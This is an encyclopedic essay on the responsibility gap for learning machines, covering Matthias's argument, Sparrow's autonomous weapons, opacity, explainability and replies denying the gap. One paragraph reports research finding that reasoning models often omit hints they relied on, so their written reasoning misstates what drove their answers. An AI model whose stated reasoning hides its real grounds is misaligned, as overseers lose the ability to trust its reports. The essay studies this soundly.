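# Opacity and the responsibility gap for learning machines

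## Matthias's argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for holding someone responsible but no one meets the conditions for it. Philosophers use the phrase mostly for learning machines, whose behaviour comes from training or experience instead of rules written by a programmer. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the passenger was not steering, and quite possibly no engineer wrote any rule that led to the collision. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He claimed that neither the maker nor the operator of such a machine controls it well enough to be fairly held responsible for everything it does. Critics have since denied that the gap exists, and engineers and lawyers have tried to close it. The argument is often confused with a complaint about opacity. A system is opaque when the people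 who need to follow how it gets from input to output cannot do so, which is a different problem from unpredictability, though many machines have both.

### Responsibility, control and the ordinary rule for machines

The supposed responsibility gap concerns moral responsibility, which is only one meaning of "responsible". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter on whether AI faces such a gap, separates the meanings with the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, and her colleagues die, she is causally responsible because she was part of what led to the deaths. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which makes her a fitting target for blame or punishment. She also has role responsibility, meaning the duties of her post, such as checking the tubes for cracks. Nobody in this debate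 doubts that people create AI systems or that engineers have duties. The gap would arise when people want to blame someone for a machine's mistake but no one is a fitting target. Liability, a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, is a separate question with its own rules.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions for holding someone responsible that most accounts share. The person had some control over the outcome, was able to know and consider the possible consequences, and acted freely. Matthias combines these conditions into the single idea of control "in a suitable sense", which he takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On his reading, agents have this control only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action, can freely decide to act, and can use those facts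 to choose from a suitable range of alternatives.

The control condition requires that a responsible person could have acted to change what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. The phrase "should have known" covers people whose ignorance is their own fault, and Matthias's formula omits it.

Matthias also says little about what it means to hold someone responsible. It can mean expecting a person to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she rightly attracts what P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, censure, gratitude or praise. Later writers call the first answerability and tie the second to culpability, or deserving blame. Matthias holds that a person must have control to be responsible in either sense.

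Ordinary machines fit the conditions well. As Matthias states the customary rule, the operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when a flaw makes it do something else. The operating manual transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator, because it describes how the machine will react and so lets the operator use it predictably. The manual need not be written down. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a person who burns the house down with one is solely to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

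Sometimes no one is responsible under the rule. For example, a technician on Earth may be steering a vehicle on Mars by radio during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. No one is at fault, and society spreads the loss through taxes or insurance. Matthias does not count this as a responsibility gap, but he draws a different conclusion when his learning rover also falls into a hole.

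The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already warned in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, that handing important tasks to computers was eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to the four barriers to accountability she described. One is the problem of many hands, where so many people each contribute a little to an outcome that it is hard to hold anyone responsible. Another is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, and so as nobody's fault. People also blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability in their licence terms. Nissenbaum took her account of blame from Joel Feinberg, who held that a person is to blame for a harm when he caused it by acting faultily. The problem of many hands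 makes it hard to tell who caused the harm, and treating bugs as unavoidable makes it hard to see the fault.

The Therac-25 is an example of what she had in mind. This computer-controlled radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. The researchers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any single person, but several people could have acted differently. Matthias makes the stronger claim that in a true responsibility gap, even a perfect investigation, with every document and witness, would find no one to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes the difference as one between an epistemic problem, where the culprits exist but are hard to identify,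 and an ontological one, where there are none.

### The argument of 2004

Matthias closes his paper with five points, most of them about engineering. The argument they support runs like this:

1. Society can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. When a machine goes on learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
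3. Human supervision, which might restore control, is often impossible, either in principle or because of its cost.
4. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
5. So there is a growing class of harms for which society cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

Without premise 4, the conclusion would still hold of any particular harm, but the obvious remedy would be to stop using the machines. Matthias mentions that choice and calls it unrealistic, since he thinks planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are beyond any simple, checkable algorithm and most citizens would not want to go without them. He has in mind two kinds of machine that people cannot adequately supervise. A radar-based flight control system has better information than the person who would be checking it. The controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor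 building, or for a nuclear power plant, works too fast and handles too many variables for anyone to follow in real time.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Matthias defends it with a short history of programming, in which the programmer gradually changes from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms".

In a conventional program, the coder writes every statement. At any moment she can inspect the machine's memory, explain what the program does and let someone else check that explanation. Every error is hers, and she can find it and fix it. With symbolic systems, such as expert systems that diagnose engine faults from a list of rules, she no longer controls the order of execution, because the software searches for deductions from the stored facts in ways she may not know. Matthias considers this loss minor, because the facts and rules are still readable and anyone can correct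 them.

A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths, or weights, of the connections between its units, rather than in a form people can read. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Engineers can feed the network test patterns and observe its outputs, but they cannot look up what it contains or, which Matthias thinks is more important, see what is missing from it. The trainer does not even need to be able to state the rule that the network ends up applying. Matthias gives the example of recognising printed characters in a noisy image, a task that is very hard to write down but almost trivial to train a network to do.

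Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, removes the distinction between training and use. If a week-long conference is held on the 34th floor of an office tower, a good lift controller will learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and will have to unlearn this the week after. It can do this only by trial and error, so it cannot work without making errors. Even if a mathematician can prove that its performance will converge on some optimum, it will make mistakes along the way, and the designer has to permit them.

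In genetic programming, the engineer sets up a population of candidate programs and lets the better ones recombine over many generations, which produces software that no person wrote. The designer of a neural network at least chose the architecture and decided what the inputs and outputs stood for, but Matthias says that genetic programming removes even that control. His last case is autonomous agents, programs or robots that move about and act without supervision. They operate out of their maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault only long after it happened. The control the programmer loses passes largely to the environment, meaning all the users and situations the machine learns from.

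This is a fair historical sketch, but it doesn't distinguish between several kinds of loss of control. As he describes them, the neural network is a problem because nobody can read it, and the lift is a problem because it keeps changing. An agent can also operate out of its programmer's sight without learning anything, as a web crawler that follows hand-written rules does. Only the continual change bears directly on premise 2 as he states it.

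### The rover, the lift and the biopsy

The examples show who gets excused and on what grounds, and the grounds turn out to vary.

In the first example, Matthias gives the Mars vehicle a memory. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses that estimate to choose its route when it sees similar terrain. The vehicle then falls into a hole. The operator is excused because none of his commands sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the decision rested on facts the machine gathered after landing. Neither had control over the choice of route. But the technician in the sandstorm had no control over the loss of his vehicle either, and Matthias accepted that loss as an accident. If the two cases differ, it is because here the machine made a decision,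 and a machine cannot answer for its decisions.

In Matthias's lift example, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses a business meeting, and his company loses a good deal of money. The manufacturer points out that the lift had changed its own parameters to suit the traffic in the building, so no one at the factory could have predicted or prevented this particular delay. This is the purest case of premise 2, but it is incomplete because Matthias does not ask about the owner of the building, who chose to install a lift that learns.

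The third machine was a real research system that Zhou and colleagues described in 2002. It learned to spot lung cancer cells in microscope images of needle biopsies, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false positives in exchange. False positives can bring fear, expense and disruption to healthy people, but they do not kill. Matthias excuses the programmer, who did the best he could and made the system's limits known beforehand. A human expert cannot check each result and take responsibility for it, because the system is meant for places that lack one. Matthias says society has chosen a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

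This excuse differs from the lift maker's. The programmer of the cancer system controlled what matters here, which kind of error would be common, and chose sensibly. He escapes blame because he acted well, and lack of control has little to do with it. The example also doesn't depend on the machine's learning after installation. A fourth case, about Sony's robot dog AIBO, is closer to the lift. An advanced version learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible, but doesn't answer.

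Matthias makes three points in footnotes that leave room for a reply. First, he says he will not usually need to distinguish moral from legal responsibility, and he mostly treats them as one, although some legal liability does not depend on fault. When discussing the lift, he does allow that product liability differs between countries, and that one can ask who is morally responsible even where the law holds no one liable. Second, he concedes that the lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual gave no proper warning of the dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell. Third, he admits that a maker can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically. He dismisses this because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against error, and so, he thinks, no useful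 answer to the question of responsibility.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war. He imagines a pilotless aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error. A human who did the same would be charged with a war crime, so the case raises the question of whom a court should try.

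The programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent. But if they told the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, those who deploy it take on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from its experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

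Sparrow accepts that commanding officers can be held responsible for what the weapons of his day do, as they already are when artillery shells land off target. He thinks this reasoning fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does but don't determine it.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Holding it responsible means treating it as something that could be punished, and on the accounts of punishment Sparrow finds most plausible, the punished must suffer in a way that could move others to sympathy or remorse. We can imagine docking a robot's wages or destroying it, but it is much harder to imagine the robot suffering as a result. If it did, it would be a moral person whose death in battle mattered as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots instead.

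Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too immature to bear responsibility themselves. He also relies on a premise that Matthias does not use, that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He argues that this is the least respect one owes an enemy, and that grieving relatives have a right to know who killed and why. Sparrow therefore concludes that armies ought not to deploy these weapons at all, whereas Matthias expects society to keep its learning machines and calls on moral practice and legislation to deal with the gap. Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve every strike would help for a while, but he doubts that the rule would last, because the pace of combat is outrunning human reactions and enemies will attack the radio links. He adds that even a pilot who approves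 a strike may be relying on an AI's reading of the radar.

Sparrow's argument covers less ground than Matthias's. Sparrow says that unpredictability alone does not capture what he means by autonomy, and a weapon that was merely unpredictable might still fall under the artillery rule. He excuses the officer because the machine could have chosen otherwise, though he grants that the nature of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious". Matthias requires only that the people involved could neither foresee the outcome nor prevent it.

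### Matthias's own remedy

Matthias came to defend the view that if no human can fairly bear the responsibility, perhaps the machine can, at least in law. His German book *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* ("Automata as bearers of rights", 2008) began as a doctoral thesis at the Humboldt University in Berlin, and its subtitle describes it as a plea for a change in the law. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he repeated his argument that the gap exists and proposed five criteria for "purely legal responsibility", which he hoped would satisfy both philosophers and legal practice while avoiding the mind-body problem. He also suggested that "quasi-responsibility", a concept from Stahl (2006), might be a way to handle the gap.

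The book has five conditions too, which Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2020) set out and criticise in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI*. A responsible entity must have intentions, recognise and respond to reasons, and have second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. It must be able to tell the consequences it intends from those it merely foresees. It must also be legally sane, meaning that its second-order desires resemble those of the other agents around it. Matthias thought that a chess program already meets all five conditions within the small world of the board.

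He could think so because he borrowed his notion of intention from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, we may attribute beliefs and goals to a system whenever doing so is a simple way to predict its behaviour correctly, whatever is going on inside it. Most people can follow a chess program only by saying that it wants to occupy a certain square. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin answer that this doesn't show that the program has intentions. People also say that a thermostat "notices" when a room is warm, but they mean it figuratively. The aim of winning came from the people who built and trained the program.

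The objection is a good one against blaming a machine. It has less force against a legal status that serves only to get victims paid, since a fund can pay compensation even though it has no desires. But the book's proposal included criminal as well as civil responsibility, and a criminal law for machines would raise Sparrow's question of what it could mean to punish one.

### Machines that no longer learn in use

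Premise 2 describes a machine that goes on learning after delivery, but most of today's large AI models do not. Their developers fix the weights before release, and every customer uses the same weights until the next version replaces them. A developer can therefore test the very network that people will use. The lift maker could not, because the lift had changed since it left the factory by the end of the conference week. Some systems do still adapt continually, and the 2004 argument applies to them as written, but for the rest it needs another source of unpredictability.

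Developers now build agents by connecting models to web browsers, email and programming tools and letting them work for hours on tasks that the customer chooses, in settings that no one at the company foresaw. The weights stay the same, but the situations vary without limit, and any test covers only a small sample of them. Many agents also keep written notes from one session to the next, which makes them more like the Mars rover than the lift. In the rover example, only the stored images and estimates have to change on Mars, not the program. The maker of such an agent can offer much the same defence as the rover's programmer, that the method was sound and the information that caused the failure arrived later. Even with its weights fixed, a network is still a very large table of numbers that its own engineers can only partly interpret, so what Matthias wrote about black boxes applies to it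 whether or not it ever learns again.

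## What opacity hides, and whether explanation would restore responsibility

Reading a machine's internal states and predicting its behaviour are separate abilities, and people may have either one without the other. Matthias's rover is readable, since an engineer who searched its memory after the fall could probably find the terrain picture that caused the fall. But no one could have foreseen the rover's route, because the pictures did not exist until it was on Mars.

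The opposite case is a neural network that sorts medical scans and whose weights no longer change. Nobody can tell from the weights why it gives a particular diagnosis. Suppose its developers test it on ten thousand scans from patients whose condition they already know, and it misses 2% of the tumours. They can then estimate fairly well how often it will miss a tumour, but not in which patients. The estimate holds only while new scans resemble the old ones, so the network may do worse at a hospital with a different scanner. Physicists have long used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by repeating a calculation many times with random inputs, even though some of them were also inscrutable in practice. Schliesser recalls in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) that the philosopher Paul Humphreys noticed about thirty years ago that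 neural networks raised questions familiar from these simulations.

A thermostat is both readable and predictable, while a neural network that keeps adjusting its weights in use may be neither. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes how a self-driving car could also be neither. The car is unpredictable if new data keep changing how it drives, and opaque if its controllers, regulators or even designers cannot access the reasoning behind what it does.

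Unpredictability interferes with responsibility before the harm, because a person who could not have foreseen the harm fails the knowledge condition. Opacity interferes afterwards, when victims want an explanation and investigators want proof. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on a deep-learning system and cannot tell her patient the reasons for a diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the patient will also struggle to show whether anyone was careless.

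Opacity can also make a machine harder to predict. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes hypothetical software that spots threats for a security service and flags an unarmed person as a threat. Its users cannot see how it works, so they do not know what mistakes to expect or what limits to put on its use. If a person checks the video before anyone acts, the mistake does no harm. If the same software picks targets for an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, nobody may be able to stop the attack.

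### Secrecy as a business practice

Some opacity is deliberate, and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale is mostly concerned with this kind in *The Black Box Society* (2015). He uses "black box" to mean both a flight recorder and a system whose workings are a mystery. He needs both senses because, as Rubel (2016) explains in a review of the book, governments and companies in a black box society watch people closely, while those people do not know how much information others collect about them or what happens to it.

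Pasquale names three sources of this obscurity. Real secrecy is a barrier such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty to keep quiet, such as one imposed by trade secret law or a confidentiality agreement. The third is obfuscation, which a firm uses when it cannot simply refuse a request for information, for instance by responding with millions of pages of documents.

His example from reputation scoring is the credit score. Credit bureaux gather information about a person from many places and run it through a secret formula, and lenders use the result to decide whether to lend. The formula can change in ways the borrower cannot anticipate. Rubel notes that Pasquale sees some benefit in automated scoring because it displaces the prejudices of individual loan officers. But people tend to trust a number even when it rests on earlier discrimination, and the score then continues that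 discrimination and hides it. Employers and marketers have since adopted similar methods, without the regulation that applies to credit reports.

One of his cases in search is Apple's app store, which rejected an app that mapped American drone strikes and another about suicides among workers at a contractor's factory. Apple's approval process is a legally protected secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the company was applying a standard policy fairly, avoiding politics or protecting itself from bad publicity. Google has a better reason to keep its ranking formula secret, since website owners would otherwise game it. But a rival business missing from the results cannot find out whether the formula or a deliberate intervention kept it out.

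The example from finance is the computer models that banks used to value mortgage-backed securities before the crash of 2008. The models understated the risks and were too complex for any single analyst to understand, but people trusted their outputs. Pasquale thinks this encouraged wishful thinking and "opportunist misuse of models to validate sharp business practices".

The book is mainly about the conduct of firms, and machine learning is incidental to these cases. In his *Interview on the Black Box Society* (2015), Pasquale described its central subject as "the suppression or destruction of knowledge". His remedies fit that subject: limits on the information employers may use in hiring, wider anti-discrimination law, a larger role for the Federal Trade Commission in policing how platforms treat competitors, and better-funded financial regulators who are more willing to prosecute. Pasquale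 calls demanding transparency "only the first step".

Rubel asks what transparency is supposed to achieve. If its purpose is to help people improve their scores, it is worth having only if they can use it that way, and stricter regulation might help them more. If its purpose is to respect people by not letting secret formulas govern their lives, firms owe them an explanation even when it does them no practical good. This second rationale is close to answerability, which a regulator reading the formula in private would not satisfy. Dewandre, in *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society*, worries instead that relying on the public to watch companies puts all the work on the watchers and suggests that bad behaviour is acceptable until someone notices it.

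None of Pasquale's cases is a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. A lender that keeps its formula secret cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody can explain its decisions. A bank that trades on a model it does not understand has chosen to do so. The secrecy may well excuse others, such as a loan officer who receives only a score from an outside firm, but not the people who imposed it. In many real cases, part of the loss of control comes from decisions about what to record and whom to tell, though Matthias wrote as though it came with the technology. This does not answer his lift example, because the lift's maker hid nothing.

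Pasquale came closer to Matthias's problem in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), where he proposed that AI systems and robots must always indicate who created, controls and owns them. For machines that learn in use, he argued that the original makers should build in limits on how the machine can change and a log of what influenced it. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft had not programmed the messages, but it should have known the danger of letting a bot learn from Twitter users. His disclosure rule would make it much easier to find someone who owes an explanation or compensation. It would not establish that the person named is to blame, because that still depends on what she knew and could have done.

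### What full disclosure would leave

Some opacity would remain even if every firm published everything. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist of technology Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, because companies and states deliberately hide their algorithms. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read code even when it is published. The third comes from machine learning itself, because a model fits its behaviour to many variables at once and need not follow steps that a person would recognise. Disclosure ends the secrecy, and training or hired experts can make up for the illiteracy, but neither removes the mismatch between how the model works and how people reason. Burrell illustrated this mismatch with a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might explain a figure 8 as two closed loops, but the network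 does not divide the task into parts like loops and strokes, so inspecting it does not reveal that kind of explanation.

Wood and Rebera make a related distinction between systems that are opaque in practice and systems that are opaque in principle. A model may be opaque in practice because it has too many connections for anyone to check, or because its developers retrain it so often that each version is obsolete before a reviewer has finished with it. A system is opaque in principle when no human is in a position to understand it, for example because its internal layers have no meaning that people can identify. They concluded in 2026 that virtually all systems that learn from large datasets, including language models, are opaque in both ways in core respects.

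They also count a system as opaque in principle if it can rewrite its own program while running, because nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. That example is weaker, since the designers could have made the system save a copy of each version.

### Whether responsibility needs an explanation

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of opaque learning systems intelligible, and its proponents present accountability as one of its benefits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary to close responsibility gaps. They use "explainability" in the basic sense that a user can study and understand how a system turns inputs into outputs.

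Explaining the software is not sufficient to restore responsibility, because the software is only part of what people need to understand. A clear account of the algorithm does not solve the problem of many hands, because it does not show which of the people involved should have acted differently. An explanation may also come too late. Specialists might work out over several months why a car crashed, but that does not mean anyone involved could have predicted the crash, or had the training and authority to prevent it.

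Explanation is also not necessary for responsibility, since people can be to blame for using something they know they do not understand. If a commander knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission and it unlawfully kills civilians, he can be culpable even if no one ever finds out why it fired. The same goes for a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about the developers, who have less power over such decisions. The argument works well for reckless deployment but helps less where the decision to deploy was reasonable, as Matthias thought it was with the lung cancer system.

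The computer scientist Joshua Kroll goes further and denies that any system is wholly inscrutable. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) distinguishes two ways of understanding software. "Intensional" understanding concerns what people designed it to do, how, and why they rejected the alternatives. "Extensional" understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. Neither requires following the calculation. For instance, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores that a risk tool called COMPAS gave to people under arrest with what those people later did. It found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

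For Kroll, "inscrutable" is usually an excuse. Developers who apply a learning algorithm to data without asking what it ought to capture have made a choice, perhaps out of laziness, and he calls that choice malpractice. His example is a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by their clothes. Good clothes may go with a good income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy, and the model would fail a proper review. He says the same about systems whose past behaviour no one can reproduce. Computers are deterministic, and even a program that uses random numbers can record what an investigator needs to rerun it.

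This is a strong reply to many claims about black boxes, and it shifts the inquiry to developers' conduct, where people can be found at fault. A developer who kept no design documents and ran no tests cannot use the product's opacity as an excuse. But Kroll accepts that perfect foresight is impossible and compares developers to doctors, whom we judge by a standard of care. Some developers will meet that standard and their systems will still do harm. A rejected applicant can also learn from the design records why the bank uses this model, and from an audit how it treats people like her, but she may still not learn why it rejected her. Kroll doubts that individual explanations are much of a remedy, because they can miss unfairness to whole groups, and a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation.

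### Giving the decision-maker reasons

The strongest case for explanation concerns a person who must decide whether to follow a machine's advice. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine Herbert, a personnel manager, and April, a black woman who applies for a management post. A hiring system is biased against black women and therefore recommends rejecting her. An independent body has accredited the system, so Herbert has good reason to trust it, and he follows the recommendation.

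Baum and colleagues hold that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour knows that she is flicking a switch but not that she is electrocuting anyone. Herbert likewise knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. If the system showed that it had relied on her postcode, hobbies and college, he might notice that the college is historically black and the neighbourhood mostly black. He would then have grounds to suspect discrimination and could less easily claim ignorance.

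A second version of the story involves no obvious wrong. Herbert has read the applications and puts April in his top three, for good but inconclusive reasons. The system leaves her off its shortlist. It might have a bug or a bias, or it might have detected that people with her particular set of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation Herbert cannot tell, so his choice is arbitrary whether he overrules the system or follows it. This matters even if he and the system usually agree, because its advice can improve his decisions only when they differ. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record sometimes settles the matter, if either Herbert or the system has clearly done better in the past, but in hiring it is often hard to know which has.

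Herbert needs an explanation that gives the system's reasons, their weight, and the part each played. In another variant, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and also as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who is not scrupulous, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be good for the company. If the system reports only that it would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he cannot tell which of these judgments he is disagreeing with.

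This is compatible with much of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say. They point out that an explanation after an accident does not give anyone foresight. Herbert gets his explanation before he acts, and he does not need to have predicted the recommendation because he can already see it. So an explanation can restore the knowledge condition when a person reviews the output before it takes effect. It cannot do so for Matthias's rover, because no one was able to review the rover's decisions before it reached the hole.

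The reasons an explanation gives may not be the real ones. Baum and colleagues require an explanation to pick out the information that actually produced the recommendation. They admit that a network may contain no decision process of the right kind, or one that is hidden from us or too complicated to grasp. They therefore propose approximate explanations. The existing method LIME takes a single case and builds a simpler model that behaves like the original on similar inputs. It can reveal that an image classifier labelled a picture "wolf" because there was snow in it. They observe that human explanations also simplify and are still useful.

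But an approximation can match the output and get the reason wrong. Herbert would then be confident in a mistaken explanation, and would have a better excuse than before. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but researchers have found it unreliable as the kind of explanation he needs. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at the cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A manager reading that reasoning would often not have learned what determined the answer.

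Explanation also takes time, and Baum and colleagues accept that a self-driving car in an emergency cannot explain itself to a passenger and wait for a decision. If such cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, they think it may be right to let the cars drive and leave the responsibility gap open.

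## Arguments that there is no gap, or that it does little harm

Leaving a responsibility gap open for safer cars is a trade-off only if the gap exists, and several philosophers deny that it does. Some think Matthias was wrong to say that makers and operators lack control. Others agree with him about control but doubt that blame is the right thing to look for, or that its absence matters.

### The choice to use an unpredictable machine

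An operator who cannot control a machine may still have chosen to switch it on. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), the philosopher Deborah Johnson separates two decisions that Matthias and Sparrow treat as one. A society that decided to release machines nobody can understand or control would still have to decide whether to accept that no human is responsible for what they do.

Funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public push a design in different directions. Johnson thinks people overlook the second decision because they imagine that each invention leads inevitably to the next. She cites a 2012 report for the US Defense Department that favoured robots that support human decisions over more independent robots. She admits that a gap may occur, but says it would be "the result of human choices". By responsibility she mostly means accountability, a relationship in which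 someone must explain and justify their conduct to others who can question and judge it and impose consequences. People set up such relationships through laws, codes of conduct and shared expectations, so the nature of a machine cannot rule them out.

But a society's decision to hold someone accountable does not by itself make it fair to blame that person, and Matthias's claim was about fairness. The choices Johnson describes are also spread over many people and many years, which brings back the problem of many hands. Her argument works better when applied to a particular person who deploys a particular machine.

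Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make that narrower case against Sparrow, who had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. They reply that when a child soldier kills, the adults who armed, trained and led him are clearly responsible. Giving dangerous tools to someone who is only nearly competent to use them is negligent, like handing a learner driver the keys and staying at home. They allow for a gap when two ten-year-olds commit a murder that their parents could not have foreseen, but those parents had not sent their children out to do anything dangerous. Wood (2024) likewise holds that in almost every case some human is responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows.

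The person who deploys a machine may also know quite accurately how much harm to expect. Suppose a hospital gives an AI cancer test with a 5% false-positive rate to 1,000 healthy people. It will wrongly alarm about 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 7, so the number will usually fall between 36 and 64. With a million healthy people, the number will usually be within about 430 of 50,000, a margin of less than 1%. The more widely hospitals use the test, the smaller this percentage margin becomes. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) still identifies an "anticipatory gap", because no one can foresee when, where or for whom the errors will occur.

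People can be to blame for harm without knowing who their victims will be, so error rates can help in assigning responsibility, although Matthias thought they could not. A shopkeeper who knows that one bottle in twenty on his shelves is contaminated is to blame for every poisoning, even if he did not know who would buy the bottles, because he had no good reason to sell them. The hospital may have a good reason to use its test. If the test catches many cancers early and a false alarm means only a second scan, the hospital did nothing wrong and is to blame for none of the 50 false alarms. It is to blame for all of them if it knew the error rate and had no such reason to use the test.

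The hospital also needs to know the rate. There may be no reliable figure for an agent working in untested settings, so whoever deploys it takes a risk of unknown size. That makes it easier to accuse the deployer of recklessness, but it does not settle the case of someone who tested carefully, had good reason to go ahead and still caused harm.

### Bridges and drugs

Careful people caused harm with machines long before machines could learn. Simpson and Müller give the example of a bridge, which engineers must build to a "tolerance level", the reliability it ought to have given its cost, its value and who would suffer if it failed. The specification might cover temperatures from −20 to 50°C, a life of 100 years, earthquakes up to 5.0 on the Richter scale and vehicles up to 5 tons. If a driver takes a 7-ton truck across and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because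 the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, perhaps no one is responsible, because building a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere.

For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product met its standard. Simpson and Müller suppose that no more than 1 in 1,000 people who take the malaria drug mefloquine ought to hallucinate. Only figures for everyone who took the drug could show whether it is within that limit. They hold that the company is still responsible for the harm, because it sells a product that it knows can injure people, but that it need not be blameworthy. They accept that autonomous weapons can leave this "blameworthiness gap", but they think the moral question is whether such weapons distribute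 risk fairly. They give governments the duty of regulating the weapons.

This makes the gap look much less strange than Matthias did. His lung cancer system, for instance, seems to be the same kind of case as the drug. But the comparison relies on a standard of reasonable care, and no agreed standard yet exists for AI. An engineer can list the loads and temperatures a bridge must withstand, but no one can write a similar list for an agent that takes on whatever task a customer gives it, or say how many failures of which kinds would be acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore accuse "deflationists" such as Simpson and Müller of underestimating how new AI is.

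Lang and colleagues object even where medicine does have a standard. They describe a radiologist who suspects a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Lang and colleagues argue that it begs the question to say he followed the standard of care and there is nothing more to discuss, because this assumes that meeting the clinical standard is enough to make the decision morally acceptable.

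Without a standard, it is hard to say who was careless, but someone may still have been. Simpson and Müller also find it plausible that the public is responsible when an engineer meets a legal requirement that is too lax and cannot be expected to know this. This is only a partial answer, because a bereaved family would find it difficult to resent the public.

### Answering for harm without being to blame

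In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that any gap exists. The legal philosopher John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If we can trace responsibility for a machine's action to a human, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then the demand to hold someone responsible was a mistake, and there is still no gap. Tigard adds that it may be appropriate to attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines.

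The second half of this argument needs more support. It is a mistake to want someone to blame for a lightning strike, because nobody made the lightning. But when a company sells a machine for profit and the machine kills someone, the family's wish for a response seems reasonable even if every engineer was careful, though they may want something other than blame.

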